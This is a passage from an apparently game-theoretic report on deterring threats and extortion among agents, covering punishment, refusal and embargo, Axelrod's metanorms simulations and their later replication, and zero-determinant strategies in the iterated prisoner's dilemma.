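The analysis so far assumes that nobody makes threats. If somebody does, the others could try to make threats unprofitable. Suppose Carol announces that she will destroy $2,000 of Alice's money, at a cost of $300 to herself, if Alice threatens anyone. Carol's announcement is itself a threat, because she makes a demand and gains nothing from the harm. It also counts as a threat under the counterfactual test, as does the police negotiator's warning to the hostage-taker. A strict no-threat norm therefore forbids the announcement. The norm also forbids rewarding threats, so Alice would violate it even by letting Carol's warning influence her.

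Agents could make an exception for harm that deters threats, but they would then have to agree on what counts as a threat. If Alice regards her demand as an offer and Carol punishes her for it, Alice sees the punishment as an unprovoked attack and may punish Carol in return. Kokotajlo's two artificial intelligences end up at war this way because they define bullying differently. When agents disagree about definitions, refusing threats is safer than punishing them, since an agent that mistakes an offer for a threat and refuses it usually loses only a good trade.

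A third response is to stop cooperating with the threatener, as in an embargo. The table compares it with punishment and refusal.

| | Cost to the agent who responds | Loss to the threatener | Is the response a threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Punishment** | The cost of inflicting harm | The harm | Yes |
| **Refusal** | The harm, if the threatener carries out the threat | The payment, and the cost of carrying out the threat | No |
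| **Withdrawal** | Whatever the threatener would have given in return | The value of the lost cooperation | Usually not |

Withdrawing help from Alice isn't a threat if the other agents have their own reasons to stop helping her. They may have helped her only because they expected her to help them, and her threat may show that she is an unreliable partner. Axelrod, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), makes a similar point about promises. In a society where few people keep their promises, you would benefit from seeking out those who do and avoiding the others, so you would punish promise-breakers without sacrificing anything. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) likewise contrasts punishment with indirect reciprocity, which can support norms without requiring agents to reduce their own short-term payoffs by punishing others.

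The case is less clear if Alice remains a good partner and the others give up profitable trades to change her behavior. By the cost test, they are spending resources on leverage. But they are only withholding a benefit, so they leave her no worse off than if they had never dealt with her.

### How much cooperation there has to be to lose

Let *e* be what Alice expects to earn from a threat, *g* the value to her of the cooperation she could lose, and *δ* the probability that the others find out and withdraw it. She does better to refrain if

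*δg* > *e*.

If the threat earns her $700 on average, as in the earlier illustration, and there is a 50% chance that the others find out, the cooperation must be worth more than $1,400 to her.

Much of the value of cooperation may lie in the future. Suppose cooperation is worth $100 to Alice in each round, and a threat would gain her between $400 and $900. The others are certain to find out about the threat and would then stop cooperating with her. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, the future rounds are worth $900 to her on average, so she refrains. If the chance is 80%, they are worth only $400, so she makes the threat. If she will never deal with the others again, they have no future cooperation to withdraw.

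When others stop cooperating with a group, it loses only the cooperation that its members can't provide for one another. Suppose the players in the first table agree on the Nash bargaining solution and also find ways to threaten each other. Player 3 would lose about 2.67 if the others withdrew, so it would avoid any threat that earned less than that. Players 1 and 2 would each gain 0.67 if player 3 withdrew, so an embargo wouldn't deter them. The stable outcome, (5, 5, 3), keeps players 1 and 2 from leaving, but player 3 gains nothing from cooperating, so an embargo wouldn't deter it either.

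An embargo also works only if enough agents join it. Axelrod describes how the United States asked its allies to stop supplying parts for a Soviet gas pipeline after the Soviet Union supported the suppression of the Solidarity movement in Poland. The allies refused because they didn't want to bear the cost. The United States then imposed sanctions on foreign companies that defied the ban.

### Punishing those who don't punish

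Axelrod defines a metanorm as a norm of punishing people who fail to punish. To study whether metanorms help, he first simulated a norms game without one. Twenty players each have four opportunities to defect per generation. A defector gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. Each opportunity has a known probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given player will see the defection. Anyone who sees it can punish the defector, who then loses 9 points, while the punisher loses 2.

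A strategy has two parts, boldness and vengefulness. A player defects only if the probability of detection is below her boldness, and her vengefulness is the probability that she punishes a defection she sees. After each generation, the most successful players leave two copies of their strategies and the least successful leave none, with occasional random mutations.

Axelrod ran the simulation five times for 100 generations. One run ended with moderate vengefulness and almost no boldness, two with little of either, and two with high boldness and almost no vengefulness. The runs had ended at different stages of the same process. First, vengeful players punished defection, so boldness fell. Punishing brought the punisher no direct benefit, so vengefulness then fell too, and players could defect safely again.

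In the metanorms game, players can also punish anyone who sees a defection and lets it pass. The punished player loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2, as when they punish a defector. All five runs ended with a norm against defection. The norm still collapsed if the players started with too little vengefulness. The model also assumes that players are equally inclined to punish defectors and those who tolerate defection. If the two were not linked, Axelrod warns, players could stop punishing those who tolerate defection, then stop punishing defectors too.

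Metanorms can also support harmful norms. Axelrod cites a 1930 lynching in Texas, where someone in the mob hit a man in the mouth with a bottle for saying the lynching was a shame. The same mechanism could enforce a norm of giving in to threats. Metanorms can also favor powerful groups. When Axelrod simulated a group of 20 players and a group of 10, and made punishment hurt the larger group only a third as much, metanorms made it easier for the larger group to restrain the smaller one than for the smaller to restrain the larger. Powerful threateners might therefore support a norm that protects them but not their targets.

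Later work casts doubt on how long metanorms can sustain a norm. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, repeated both simulations 1,000 times for up to a million generations. Without metanorms, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. With metanorms, the norm was nearly always in place after 100 generations but usually collapsed in the long run.

The reason is that the few defections that still occur are very hard to see. A defector gains 3 points while everyone else loses 1, which puts her 4 points ahead. Suppose the other 19 players punish every defection they see, and each sees this one with probability *S*. On average, she then loses 171*S* points from being punished, and each of the others loses 2*S* from punishing her, so she stays ahead only if *S* is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. Someone who does see such a defection can safely ignore it, because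 others are unlikely to notice. Vengefulness therefore declines, and defectors eventually come out ahead again.

A stronger temptation to defect can protect the norm. When Galan and Izquierdo raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs, because more frequent defections gave players more opportunities to catch those who didn't punish. The norm quickly collapsed when they cut the cost of punishing non-punishers, and the severity of that punishment, to a tenth. They consider these lower values more realistic, since people who grumble at a latecomer rarely grumble at others for not complaining. The results also changed when they selected successful strategies in other ways.

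These findings suggest that a norm against threats could weaken if it succeeded, because agents would rarely have to enforce it. But the collapse depends on strategies changing at random. According to *Axelrod's metanorms models*, without mutation, a population that all followed one strategy would keep following it. Updateless agents who keep to their policies are closer to this case, although they could get stuck with a bad norm as easily as with a good one.

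### Extortion in repeated games

Players who meet repeatedly can extort one another without an explicit threat or outside enforcement. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes zero-determinant strategies, which let one player fix a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs. Suppose Alice and Bob repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma described at the start of the report, and Alice bases each choice on the previous round.

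| Previous round | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Probability that Alice cooperates next | Change in her cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | $3 | $3 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| **Only Alice cooperated** | $0 | $5 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| **Only Bob cooperated** | $5 | $0 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| **Neither cooperated** | $1 | $1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column compares the probability that she cooperates next with what she just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row, it equals

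[(Alice's payoff − 1) − 3(Bob's payoff − 1)]/26.

Her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so these changes must average zero in the long run. Alice's average earnings above $1 are therefore three times Bob's, whatever he does. If he always cooperates, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and earns an average of $3.73 per round to his $1.91. If he always defected, both would get only $1 per round, so he does better to accept the unequal deal.

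This is closer to hard bargaining than to extortion in the sense used here. When Alice defects, she gains from it in that round, and Bob ends up with more than if they had never cooperated. He is worse off only compared with full cooperation, which would pay them $3 each.

The strategy does badly against itself. If Alice and Bob both use it, each must earn three times as much above $1 as the other, which is possible only if both earn exactly $1. In a large population of extortioners, someone who always cooperated would earn $1.91, more than the rest. Adami and Hintze (2013) showed that zero-determinant strategies are not evolutionarily stable unless the players who use them can recognize one another, and they expected other players to evolve ways around such recognition. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) found that extortioners can help cooperation get started in large populations but don't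 remain dominant there. They do better in small populations, or when two separate populations evolve at different speeds. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that, except in very small populations, evolution favors generous strategies, which accept more than their share of any loss from incomplete cooperation.

People resist extortion even when giving in would earn them more. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had volunteers play against either extortionate or generous computer programs. The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents but less than the generous programs, because people refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate ones. Such resistance is relatively cheap, since Alice's strategy loses her three dollars for every dollar Bob gives up.

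### Agents who meet once or never

Agents who meet only once can't withdraw future cooperation or use zero-determinant strategies, which need many rounds. They can still refuse threats, and third parties who learn of a threat may punish or avoid the threatener. Agents who never meet can't learn of threats by observation. In the norms game, they would correspond to players whose defections nobody sees, so any player with boldness above zero would defect. Metanorms wouldn't help, because nobody could see who had failed to punish.

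Distant agents would have to predict threats instead of detecting them. Suppose they give help worth $1,000 to Alice's values for each agent like her, unless they predict that such agents make threats. If their forecast is correct with probability *a*, abstaining from threats increases the expected help by 1,000(2*a* − 1) dollars. This exceeds the $700 from a threat only if *a* is above 85%. Alice also has to predict that others would respond this way, since she will never see whether they help.

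Distant agents also can't direct their response at Alice alone. To withhold help from threateners who love art, they have to do less for art, which also hurts art lovers who make no threats. Alice bears this loss if she cares about art everywhere. If she cares only about her own region, distant agents have no help to withdraw because they could never help her.

Punishment at a distance would itself be an acausal threat, so Carol would have the same reason to bluff as any distant threatener. Withdrawing help is more credible because it saves the agent resources.

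Some other results don't depend on observation. Treutlein's theorem assumes only additive separability, which suits agents in separate regions whose values add up across those regions. The agents would still have to work out independently which coalition to join, which he expects to make ECL harder to put into practice. Extortion does poorly against itself, and this also matters to an agent whose choices correlate with those of others, since she should expect similar agents to adopt the same policy.

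Agents may also come to dislike making threats, whatever the consequences. Axelrod describes people who have internalized a norm so strongly that breaking it would hurt them more than it would benefit them. Such agents follow the norm without enforcement, even if nobody could ever find out what they did. But he points out that a norm can collapse even when most people have internalized it, if nobody has an incentive to punish the rest.
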